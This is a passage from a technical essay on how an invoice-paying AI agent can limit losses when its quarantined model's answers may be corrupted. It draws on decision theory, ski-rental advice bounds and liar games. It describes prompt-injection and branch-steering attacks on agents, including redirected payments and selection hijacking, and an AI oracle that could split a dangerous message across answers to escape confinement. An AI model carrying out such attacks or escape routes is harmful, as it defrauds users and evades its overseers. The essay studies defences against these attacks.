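gives p = 0.25% / q_max. At a q_max of 10% the agent pays on 2.5% of yes answers, at 1% it pays on 25%, and at 0.25% or less it pays on all of them. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a similar progression, which Jörg Stoye derived in 2012 for a planner whose experiment may not carry over to the population that matters. When the possible mismatch is small compared with the statistical noise, the planner should follow the experiment exactly as if it were valid. With a larger mismatch, the planner should weaken the signal by randomising, and beyond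 some point should ignore it.

Many people find randomising hard to accept, since two identical invoices may be treated differently. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) calls it a "maybe controversial feature", and shows that only randomised rules can achieve minimax regret once the doubt in its model is large enough. Randomising also has some practical merit against an attacker. Even if every forgery got a yes, a forger facing an agent that pays one invoice in 401 would collect about €15 per attempt on average, less than the €20 each attempt costs.

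A more technical objection is that an option the agent would never take can change its choice between two others. Suppose the agent can't randomise and must either send an invoice to staff or pay a small deposit at once. The deposit is worth €8 to the company if the invoice is genuine and loses €10 if it is forged. The largest regret is €8 for staff and €10 for the deposit, so the agent chooses staff. Now suppose it can also pay in full, which is worth €15 more than sending the invoice to staff if the invoice is genuine. The largest regret for staff rises to €15 while the deposit's stays at €10, so the agent switches to the deposit. It would never pay in full, because that could lose €6,000. A forger might exploit this by offering a generous discount for immediate payment, just to increase the regret of sending the invoice to staff.

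Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that consistency between menus has no value for its own sake. It matters more to avoid an option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, which minimax regret does whenever it gives a unique answer. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, even treats these reversals as the observable sign that someone perceives the odds as ambiguous. Manski's reply is fair for a planner with a fixed list of policies, but weaker if an opponent can add to the list.

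Minimax regret does not always use evidence better than maximin. According to *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026), if the goal is a good median or other quantile instead of a good average, some ways of collecting the data leave minimax regret as uninformative as maximin can be.

### Allowing for a share of corrupted answers

Both rules treat a 90% chance of forgery the same as a 0.01% chance. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) offers a rule in between. It begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn typically prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability explains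 this, because preferring the first urn for black implies that black has a chance below one half in the second, and preferring it for red implies the same about red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such people have a set of probabilities in mind and judge each bet by its lowest expected value over the set. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but a less familiar one is that mixing two equally good bets never makes a person worse off. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

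To apply the rule, the company needs a set. A natural one starts from the measured figures and assumes that an adversary chose an unknown share of the answers, up to ε. (Statisticians use the same mixture to study corrupted data.) The value of paying on a yes is then

(1 − ε) × (expected value on the measured figures) + ε × (worst outcome).

If 1% of invoices are forged and 3% of forgeries get a yes, paying on a yes is worth €13.08 on average. The agent should therefore pay if (1 − ε) × 13.08 > ε × 6,000, which holds when ε is below about 0.22%, or one yes in 460. At ε = 0 the rule uses only the measured figures, and at ε = 1 it is Wald's maximin.

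The company doesn't need an exact value for ε, which nobody knows any better than q. It only has to judge whether an attacker could plausibly control more than one yes in 460, because the rule changes abruptly at that point. A company pays on every yes if it believes ε is 0.20% and never pays if it believes ε is 0.25%. For a model that reads text written by strangers, it is hard to rule out that an attacker could control more than one yes in 460.

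Underestimating ε is the more dangerous mistake. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, study a doctor who chooses the treatment whose worst possible outcome is best, where an adversary may shift some of the patient's measurements by up to a fixed distance. Allowing a larger shift can never improve the worst outcome, so a doctor who allows too little will think a treatment safer than it is. They also tested ways of choosing which further patient records to look up before deciding. Methods designed to find the treatment that seemed best quickly led to confidence in fragile choices. A method designed to find the treatment with the best worst case did better, both on average and in the worst cases, over 5,000 disturbed examples. These disturbances all stayed within the assumed distance, so the test doesn't show how well the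 method works against an attacker who exceeds it.

*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) gives general limits on what any method can achieve when decisions are repeated over many rounds. Its framework covers the case where an adversary may alter each observation with a fixed probability. A single measure of difficulty determines both a level of performance that some method can achieve and a level that no method can beat. The gap between the two depends on how many kinds of adversary the agent has to allow for. The measure rises as the adversary gets more freedom, and the method that achieves the first level works even if the adversary adapts from one round to the next.

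### Putting a limit on the loss

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed first setting a limit on how much worse than the minimax result the worst case may be. The decision-maker then chooses the rule that does best on average within that limit, using probabilities guessed from past experience.

For invoices, the minimax loss is zero. If the company decides that it can bear a loss of €600 on any one invoice, it pays automatically when the model answers yes and the invoice is for €600 or less. Without this limit, the measured figures would justify automatic payment of any invoice up to about €47,000, which shows how heavily an expected-value calculation depends on a guess about forgers. The limit also makes the guess less important, because it raises the share of forgeries that the company can tolerate among yes answers from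 0.25% to 2.4%.

Hodges and Lehmann limit the average loss, so paying one yes in ten at random would also satisfy a limit of €600. But one bad payment would still cost €6,000, which a ceiling prevents. Unlike the €666 cap in the previous section, which depended on the forger's costs and success rate, the ceiling depends only on how much the company can afford to lose.

This is the main attraction of the rule, but it also leads to the usual criticism that the limit is arbitrary. Nothing in the theory favours €600 over €300. The company could answer that it has to choose some number under any of these rules, and that it knows more about its own finances than about ε. A more serious problem is that a limit on each invoice doesn't limit the total. A hundred successful forgeries at €600 each would cost €60,000, so the company would also need a daily or monthly limit.

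The table applies the rules to an invoice that received a yes. The last row relies on the assumption that half of all genuine invoices are for €600 or less.

| Rule | Share of yes answers paid | Average gain per yes if the measured figures hold | Average loss on a forgery that gets a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value on the measured figures | 100% | €13.08 | €6,000 |
| Maximin | 0% | €0 | €0 |
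| Minimax regret, nothing excluded | 0.25% | €0.03 | €15 |
| Minimax regret, at most 1% forged | 25% | €3.26 | €1,496 |
| Set of probabilities, ε = 0.1% | 100% | €13.08 | €6,000 |
| Set of probabilities, ε = 1% | 0% | €0 | €0 |
| Hodges–Lehmann, €600 limit | about 50% | about €7 | at most €600 |

Minimax regret and the set of probabilities each appear twice and lead to opposite decisions, because the company allowed for different possibilities each time. Which possibilities it allows for often matters more than which rule it uses. For an accounts department, the Hodges–Lehmann rule seems the most practical, because it keeps much of the saving and its guarantee holds even if every guess about forgers is wrong.

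### The exact price of a guarantee

For some simple problems, computer scientists have found exactly how much performance an agent must give up to be safe from bad advice. They divide a method's cost by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. The method's consistency is the largest this ratio can be when the advice is right, and its robustness is the largest it can be when an adversary chooses the advice. Lower values are better for both.

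The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs €1 a day and buying them costs €B. A skier doesn't know how many days the season will last and must decide each morning whether to keep renting. With B = 10, a skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it lasted ten days or more, and otherwise rent throughout. Without advice, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In the worst case, this costs €19 when €10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9.

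Suppose an adviser says either "rent" (the season will be shorter than ten days) or "buy". A skier who always obeys does perfectly if the advice is right. But false advice to rent could keep the skier renting for a hundred days, and the ratio has no upper limit. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) analyses a more careful plan. If the advice is to rent, the skier rents but still buys on day 10 if the season gets that far. This precaution adds no cost when the advice is right, because the season then ends before day 10. If the advice is to buy, the skier waits until day k to buy.

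When correct advice is to buy, the skier pays k − 1 in rent and then B, against an optimum of B, which gives a ratio of 1 + (k − 1)/B. False advice to buy does most damage if the season ends on day k, just after the purchase. The skier has then paid the same amount when renting for k days would have been enough, so the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/k. For B = 10:

| Day of purchase k | Ratio if the advice is right | Ratio if an adversary chose it |
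|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Waiting one day adds at most 10% to the cost if the advice was right and nearly halves the damage if it was wrong. Each further day of waiting adds less protection. By day 10, the advice no longer affects what the skier does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can do better, even with a cleverer plan or more detailed advice. Suppose a method stays within 1.2 times the optimum when its advice is right. Given correct advice about a 13-day season, where the optimum is €10, it can spend at most €12. It can't rent throughout, because that costs €13, and it must buy by day 3, because buying on day 4 also brings the total to €13. Now suppose an adversary gives the same advice in a season that ends on the day the method buys. The method's input is the same up to that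 point, so it buys on the same day as before. If that is day 3, it pays €12 instead of €3, a ratio of 4, and if it buys earlier the ratio is worse. The argument works however long the advice is, because the adversary only has to copy it.

More detailed advice does help in some other problems. In online bidding, a player makes rising bids until one reaches a hidden number, then pays the sum of the bids. Doubling the bid each time costs at most 4 times the hidden number, and no fixed sequence guarantees less. If an adviser names the number, the player can choose a doubling sequence that includes it, and pays at most twice the number if the adviser is right. If the adviser is wrong, the player still pays at most 4 times the number, the same limit as without advice, because the bids still double. With only a few bits of advice, the player can't always hit the number exactly, and Angelopoulos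 and colleagues show that they then can't guarantee a ratio of 2 when the advice is right while keeping the limit of 4 when it is wrong.

In other problems, hedging can be worse than ignoring the advice. One algorithm for keeping a list in order alternates between following the advice and using a safe rule. With full trust, it guarantees a competitive ratio (lower is better) of 1.67 when the advice is right and 2.5 when it is wrong. At the most cautious setting, the guarantees are 2 and about 2.31. The safe rule alone guarantees 2 in both cases, so an agent cautious enough to choose that setting would do better to use only the safe rule.

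### What randomising adds, and what it needs

The adversary in the ski-rental proof knows which day the skier will buy, but can't know this if the skier picks the day at random. If a ratio of w is acceptable when the advice is bad, a randomised method can achieve a ratio of w × ln(w/(w − 1)) when the advice is good, compared with w/(w − 1) for a fixed day. These formulas assume a large purchase price, so the fixed-day figure for w = 4 differs slightly from the one above.

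| Ratio against bad advice | Good advice, fixed day | Good advice, random day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.39 |

Randomising cuts the extra cost of the guarantee by more than half. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that no randomised method can improve on this. The proof treats the probability of buying on each day as an unknown. The requirements for good and bad advice then become linear constraints, and the best trade-off is the solution to a linear program.

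The guarantee holds only on average, so the skier can do worse on an unlucky draw. It also depends on random numbers that the adversary can neither see nor influence, which Angelopoulos and colleagues assume explicitly. An agent would not satisfy this assumption if it asked a language model to "choose at random" after the model had read the attacker's text.

The same limits hold outside ski rental. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) considers a network revealed piece by piece, in which the method must choose points so that every link has at least one chosen end. The paper proves that, for any λ between 0 and 1, any deterministic method with a robustness of 1 + 1/λ has a consistency of at least 1 + λ. This is the ski-rental trade-off for a large purchase price. The proof uses a star-shaped network and advice to choose the centre. Choosing the centre is like buying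 skis, since one choice covers every link, and choosing the outer points one at a time is like renting.

Random errors don't carry this penalty. Emek, Gil and colleagues (2023) study advice that gets through with probability α in each round and is otherwise replaced by random bits. One of their problems is deciding which pages a computer should keep in a small, fast memory. For a memory of 1,000 pages, they show that a standard randomised method loads at most about 15 times as many pages as the optimum without advice, and at most 4 times as many if good advice arrives half the time. Their guarantee is never worse than it was without advice, because failed advice is replaced by random bits and not by bits an adversary chose. The method also doesn't need to know α.

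The trade-off is worse in the invoice example than in ski rental. For each additional percentage point of yes answers that the agent pays, it saves 15 cents on a genuine invoice and adds €60 to the average loss on a forged one, and this trade-off never improves. A skier can protect against bad advice cheaply at first because renting for another day postpones the decision. This is a form of deferral, which means delaying an action until more evidence is available. An accounts agent gets a similar benefit only if it can wait cheaply, for example by holding the payment for two days while the supplier confirms the invoice by telephone.

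The skier's opponent also doesn't learn, whereas the player in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) faces the same adaptive opponent many times and receives predictions of its payoffs or behaviour. Against some opponents, reliable predictions of behaviour reduce the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment from exponential to polynomial in the size of the game. If the predictions may be wrong, the player would like a guarantee of doing almost as well as the best commitment allows when they are accurate, and about as well as the best single action in hindsight when they are not. Handina and colleagues prove that in general no player can have both guarantees.

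The two aims conflict in the invoice example. Suppose an adviser tells the company that each forgery costs €20 to make and that 3% of forgeries get a yes, so the company commits to paying on only 11% of yes answers. Forgers stay away if the adviser is right, but if there were never any forgers, the company receives the same mail and gives up €12.67 on every genuine invoice for nothing. The only way to find out is to relax the rule, which brings the forgers back if the adviser was right.

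## How much can one corrupted answer do?

Most of the rules above treat the €6,000 loss on a forged invoice as fixed, but a designer can also change what an answer can cause. The usual method is to restrict the answer's form, so that even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can convey very little. This stops injected commands but limits the loss much less, because the loss depends on what the agent does with the answer.

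### Answers the agent can pass on but not read

The strictest restriction is to keep the answer from the agent altogether. Willison's design does this with labels such as VAR2, which Jacob and colleagues call opaque variables.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) works out which tasks an agent can do this way. It calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions completes it whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can fetch them into a variable and pass the variable on. Adding a meeting to the calendar if one of the emails asks for it is not, because the agent must learn something about the emails before choosing its next step.

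Opaque variables keep the agent from reading the attacker's words, but the agent can still send them on. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would forward as if it were real. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a worse example, in which the quarantined model quotes the user's notes in a reply and the agent sends it as planned.

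### Numbers, yes or no, and fixed choices

Jacob and colleagues' method, type-directed privilege separation, lets the agent read numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set. The quarantined model may return these values in lists, but the lists must be short because a long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence. Free text stays in opaque variables.

They tested the method on three agents. The first is the shopping agent described earlier, which sees two scores for each customer review. The second arranges meetings by email and receives only the other person's choice from a fixed set of time slots. The third repairs software. Its quarantined model reads a stranger's bug report and returns the type of bug and the files and line numbers to look at. Another model, which has not seen the report, proposes three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report then returns the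 number of the best plan.

| Agent | Benign utility, unprotected | Benign utility, protected | Attack success rate, unprotected | Attack success rate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lose nothing, because a few scores or time slots contain all they need. The repair agent loses about a third of its successes, because line numbers can't convey everything a bug report explains in ordinary language.

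Each test used one fixed hostile instruction. The shopping agent's was to leave the page, the scheduler's was to reveal the user's calendar, and the repair agent's was to create a stray file. None was meant to produce a false score, a false time slot or a misleading line number, all of which fall outside the threat model.

Attacks on a model's answers often succeed. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that can only choose from a fixed list. On questions a model had originally answered correctly, their attacks produced the wrong answer they wanted in 32% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model.

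*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends the restricted types to web browsing. Software replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with labelled placeholders, and the agent can ask a quarantined model typed questions about the content behind each placeholder. On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

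Nikolić and colleagues assume an attacker who can make the quarantined model return any answer of the permitted type. They regard most false values as a loss of usefulness, not a security problem. The exception is what they call selection hijacking, which can occur when the agent must choose among items written by strangers, such as software repositories. The attacker writes an item that the quarantined model mistakes for the one the user wants, and the agent acts on it. They suggest asking the quarantined model about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering, which works only if the genuine item is among the candidates.

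### From trust labels to a one-bit policy

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines opaque variables with labels. Each piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything computed even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each action with consequences, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if something untrusted influenced it. The agent's conversation has a label too, so reading a single untrusted email would block all later actions of this kind. To avoid this, FIDES puts data into a variable whenever reading it would make the conversation untrusted.

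Suppose the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and add any meeting requested in them to the calendar.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their untrusted text in a variable.
2. The agent asks a quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be true or false.
3. The agent reads the answer.
4. If the answer is true, the agent has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the agent does not read.
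5. The agent creates the event from that variable.

A strict policy would forbid the last step, because the agent chose it after reading something untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore add the answer's type to its label. They order the types by how much information each can carry, with true-or-false values at the bottom, fixed lists above them and free text at the top. A designer can then write a policy that lets an untrusted value influence an action if its type can carry only a little information. They argue that a policy may accept a true-or-false answer because the untrusted material can then influence the action by only one bit.

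In their example, however, the email supplies more than one bit. The date, time and participants also come from the email, through a variable that the agent never reads. The bit determines only whether the agent creates an event, while the attacker's text supplies the details. A false calendar entry is a nuisance, but if the variable held an amount and a bank account, a similar plan would let the attacker choose how much to pay and to whom. A designer could prevent this by requiring the details to be trusted, but then the agent could not take them from the email.

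Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without its label checks. With the checks, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, leaving none. The kinds of case they excluded in these tests include attacks that alter text without changing the agent's course of action, and a false answer would look like such an attack.

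Without attacks, FIDES with its checks completed 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the setting. On average, this was eight percentage points more than the basic agent completed under the same kind of checks. Many of the failures were deliberate refusals, for example on several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

None of this tests the one-bit policy. Costa and colleagues left enforced answer types out of the agent they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) call the policy an escape hatch that FIDES's "own evaluation leaves closed". The policy would have been useful in many tasks, since more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it finds in the data.

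### Endorsing an untrusted value

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, that makes such exceptions explicit. A program must endorse an untrusted value by name before the value can influence a trusted action, so a reviewer can find every place where this happens. In their example, an agent answers an email and uses a category chosen by a quarantined model as the subject line. The function that sends mail rejects untrusted subject lines, so the program endorses the category first.

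Machine-checked proofs show that endorsing a value cannot leak secrets, because it changes only the trust label, not the list of permitted readers. An endorsement also has no effect in code that runs because of an untrusted value. So if an attacker's text becomes program code, that code can't endorse anything unless an earlier endorsement already marked the text as trusted.

The first of their two restricted forms, robust endorsement, closes this gap. It permanently marks every value it endorses and never endorses a value that is already marked, so one mistaken endorsement can't lead to a chain of others.

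The second form, small-domain endorsement, accepts only values on a fixed list. If the list has n values, each endorsement gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight categories allows at most three. Any other value stays untrusted, and the function that sends mail will reject it. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound on the information that gets through.

Their tests used ordinary endorsement, without either restriction. A banking agent written in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo. Only 423 of those runs were a serious test, since in the others the attack required an action that the agent's plan would never contain. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

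Robust endorsement would have let these payments through, because the agent endorsed each detail only once. Small-domain endorsement would have blocked them, but also every genuine bill, because the agent had no short list of acceptable account numbers. Removing endorsement altogether also blocked the attack, but it reduced the share of the 16 attack-free tasks completed from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Garby and colleagues conclude that in such cases the trust comes from the user, who chose to have the agent pay according to the file.

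### What one bit leaves out

Capacity measures how many different things an attacker can say. A yes that releases €60 carries exactly as much information as a yes that releases €600,000, so the inference behind the one-bit policy, that small capacity means small harm, does not hold.

A single bit can do so much because it activates something the attacker has already written. A forged invoice contains the amount and account number, so the forger doesn't need to get either through the quarantined model's answer. The attacker also wrote the meeting details in the FIDES example and the planted item in selection hijacking in advance.

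Restricting an answer's capacity takes some choices away from the attacker. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates in bits how strongly each passage of a model's input affects its output. In one example, a CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria. If the model could answer only "advance" or "reject", the applicant could no longer set the salary, but would still advance without the required experience.

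Capacity also adds up over several answers. With k yes-or-no answers, an attacker can select among 2^k courses of action, which is 1,024 for ten answers. Sixty answers are enough to spell out any 18-digit account number. A whole number with no upper limit can carry the account number in a single answer, even though it can't contain a command. A designer who permits numbers should therefore also set a range.

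Two corrupted answers can do serious harm together even if each would do little harm alone. Suppose the accounts agent asks whether an invoice is genuine and whether the supplier has changed its bank account. If only the first answer is a false yes, the agent pays the real supplier, who returns the money, and the mistake costs €30 in staff time. If only the second is a false yes, the agent enters the wrong bank account in the company's records, and staff correct it before the next payment, also for €30. If both are false, the agent pays €6,000 to the forger.

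Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, described this danger before anyone built agents of this kind. Their adversary is the oracle itself, a powerful AI that would use its answers to escape confinement if it could. They propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of permitted answers, sometimes just yes or no. They warn that even if every answer on the list is safe, a pair of them may not be. For example, if a five-bit answer is safe, two oracles asked for five bits each could still supply the two halves of a dangerous ten-bit message. They therefore prefer questions that divide into parts, where someone can verify the answer to each part before asking the next.

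Their design is stricter than the one-bit policy, because every answer on the list must already be safe to receive. A short list is easier to check, but it can still include an unsafe answer, such as a yes that releases €6,000.

### A bound in euros

This condition can be turned into a number. Let u(x, w) be the company's payoff when the agent acts on answer x and the true situation is w. Whatever the honest answer x would have been, an attacker can only replace it with another permitted answer x′. The company then loses u(x, w) − u(x′, w), which can never exceed

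D = max [u(x, w) − u(x′, w)],

where the maximum is over all situations and all pairs of permitted answers. In other words, D is the largest difference in outcome between any two permitted answers in the same situation. For the accounts agent, the two answers differ by €15 on a genuine invoice and by €6,000 on a forged one, so D is €6,000.

The situations must include everything an attacker could write, such as the amount on the invoice. The number of bits doesn't appear in the formula, and the two measures can rank answers in opposite orders:

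| What the answer determines | Bits | D |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 folders a document goes into, if a misfiled document costs €5 to find | 10 | €5 |
| Whether to pay an invoice of up to €600 | 1 | €600 |
| Whether to pay a €6,000 invoice | 1 | €6,000 |
| Whether to pay an invoice of any amount | 1 | No limit |

Removing answers from the list lowers D only if it removes one of the two that are furthest apart. If the agent asks several questions, x stands for the whole set of answers. When each answer has a separate effect, D is at most the sum of the individual bounds. When the effects interact, D can be far larger than that sum, as with the two questions about the supplier, where the individual bounds were €30 each but D was €6,000.

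The company can calculate D from its own procedures and finances, without knowing how good forgers are. If an attacker controls a share ε of the answers, the average loss from corruption is at most ε × D per answer. The company can lower this limit by reducing D, even though nobody knows ε.

### Lowering the bound

The simplest way to reduce D is to cap the amount that a yes can release. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach, comparing an AI agent to a customer-support worker whom some customers will inevitably deceive, so fixed software limits the refunds that any customer can get, however persuasive the story. For invoices, the software must apply the cap to the amount in the payment order, because an amount reported by the quarantined model could be false. A cap of €600 lowers D to €600 for each invoice, and a monthly limit caps the total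 for the month.

Making payments reversible also helps, but less reliably. Suppose the company can cancel a payment within two days at a cost of €50. If staff are certain to spot every forgery in that time, D falls to €50. If they spot nine out of ten, the average loss on a forged invoice that gets a yes falls to

0.9 × €50 + 0.1 × €6,000 = €645,

but D is still €6,000. Even the average may be too optimistic, because a forger who knows when staff are away can send the invoice just before a long holiday. Staff also need evidence that the forger's text hasn't reached, or they may miss the same forgeries as the model.

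The company can do better with refusals that the oracle cannot override. Suppose the software pays only into accounts that staff have entered in a supplier register, and the quarantined model cannot change the register. An outsider's forged invoice can then at worst send money to a real supplier, and D falls from €6,000 to the €30 it costs to get the money back. This raises the payment threshold from 0.25% to 15/45, or about 33%, so the company could pay on every yes even if almost a third of those invoices were forged. The register doesn't help if the supplier is the forger.

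*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer. In branch steering, hostile content determines which branch of a prepared plan the agent follows. The paper's system, COBRA, limits what the agent may do on each branch and withdraws those permissions when the agent moves to another. It also accepts values only from the user's request or an authorised source, not from untrusted content. An account number would therefore have to come from the register, even if the email contained the same digits.

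COBRA blocked every attack in its own benchmark, and attacks succeeded in every group of tests when the researchers switched off the relevant protection. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the constraints in force at that moment, so the result shows that the software enforces its constraints without showing that they are the right ones. If the constraints allowed payments of any size to a registered supplier, a false yes could still release a harmful payment.

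The damage also depends on how the agent combines the oracle's answer with the fixed rules. If it pays only when the rules allow it and the oracle's answer is yes, a corrupted yes leaves the company no worse off than the rules alone would. A corrupted no costs €15 in staff time. If a yes can instead override the rules, an attacker who corrupts the answer can obtain a payment that the rules would have blocked.

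Refusals can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that if the quarantined model's answer depends on the user's private notes, an attacker who sees the full details of refused requests can learn about those notes. In the same example, showing only which tool the software refused to run is harmless. An automatic reply to a rejected invoice should therefore not repeat the details of the payment the agent tried to make.

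## Does asking the same source more questions help?

Limiting what an answer can do doesn't make it more reliable. The easiest way to try to improve reliability is to ask the same model again. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of five answers instead of three cuts the error rate from 2.8% to 0.86%.

Repeated answers from one model are rarely independent, though. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on using majority votes in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

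N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. Telling each attempt to use a different strategy did not help.

If the model's most likely answer is wrong, voting makes an error more likely. For example, if each try has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of five tries is wrong 68% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect on hard science problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers agree with each other more often.

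*Mind the Gap* (2026) tests repetition on a task closer to checking invoices. Some online organisations let members vote on proposals and then run the code attached to the winners, so attackers submit proposals whose descriptions hide what the code does. In a single pass, a model that compared each description with its code caught 41 of 44 malicious proposals (93.2%). The majority verdict from three passes caught 43 (97.7%), and five or seven passes caught no more. The two additional proposals caught were borderline cases, and the majority missed one proposal every time.

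### Twenty questions with a liar

Mathematicians have worked out how much it helps to repeat questions and choose them more cleverly when a source lies on purpose but only a limited number of times. In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. With a million objects and no lies, 20 questions are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Stanisław Ulam asked how many are needed if the answerer may lie once.

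If the source can lie at most once, the obvious method is to ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers disagree. One lie can cause only one disagreement, so getting reliable answers to 20 questions takes at most 41.

A counting argument shows how much better any method could be. Suppose that q questions always identify one of n objects. For each object, the answerer can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could go. No sequence can belong to two objects, because the questioner could not then tell them apart. Since there are only 2^q sequences in all,

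n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

For a million objects, 24 questions are too few, because 25 million sequences don't fit into about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, 26 million sequences can fit into about 33.6 million.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy that always finds the object in 25 questions, which the count alone doesn't prove is possible. The questioner first asks about each of the 20 binary digits of the object's number. One candidate then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. Next she asks whether the object is in a group made up of the candidate that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, ten candidates remain, and each is possible only if the lie has already happened. The last four answers must then be true, which is enough to separate the ten. If the answer is yes, the candidate that fits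 every answer and the 11 others remain, and she repeats the step with a smaller group.

The saving grows with the number of lies. For two lies, the same kind of count gives a minimum of 29 questions, while repeating every question until three answers agree can take 62. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains that correcting lies can take few extra questions because the questioner asks them only where something looks wrong. Suppose the number is 300,000 and the answerer falsely says that it is above 500,000. The questioner then asks about 750,000, then 625,000 and so on, and the true answer is "below" every time. Ten such answers in a row would occur by chance only about once in a thousand games, so she goes back and checks the earlier answer.

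### Three thresholds

Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, limit the share of answers that may be false instead of the number. They show that the share the questioner can tolerate depends on the rules:

| Rules | The questioner can always win if the share of lies is |
|---|---|
| The limit applies at every point in the game | below 1/2 |
| The limit applies only to the total | below 1/3 |
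| The limit applies only to the total, and the liar sees all the questions before answering | below 1/4 |

If the limit on the share of lies applies after every answer, the liar can't save up lies for when they would do the most damage. With a 40% limit, for example, the first two answers must be true. The questioner can repeat each question until one of the two possible answers could be correct only if the liar had exceeded the limit.

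If lies are limited only in total, the liar can win by answering a third of the questions falsely. Take any three objects. A yes-or-no question separates at most one of them from the other two, and the liar gives the answer that is true of the two, so each answer is false for at most one object. Once a third of all the permitted questions have received answers that are false for one object, the liar stops considering that object and divides any further false answers between the remaining two. Each answer is false for at most one of the objects still being considered, so neither of the last two has to exceed a third, and the questioner can't tell at the end which of them is right.

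*On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) describes a strategy that works for any share of lies below a third. Suppose the questioner currently trusts that the number is between 1 and 8.

1. She asks whether it is between 1 and 4. If the answer is yes, she trusts it and continues with that range.
2. If the answer is no, she asks whether the number is between 5 and 8, instead of taking this for granted. If the answer is yes, she continues with that range.
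3. If the answer is no again, three answers contradict each other, because the number can't be between 1 and 8 but in neither half. She discards all three and returns to the range she trusted before.

At least one of the three discarded answers must be false, so each lie wastes at most three answers. If less than a third of all the answers are false, the lies can't waste every answer. To find one object among a million, this strategy takes about 60 questions if 10% of the answers may be false, and about 400 if 30% may be.

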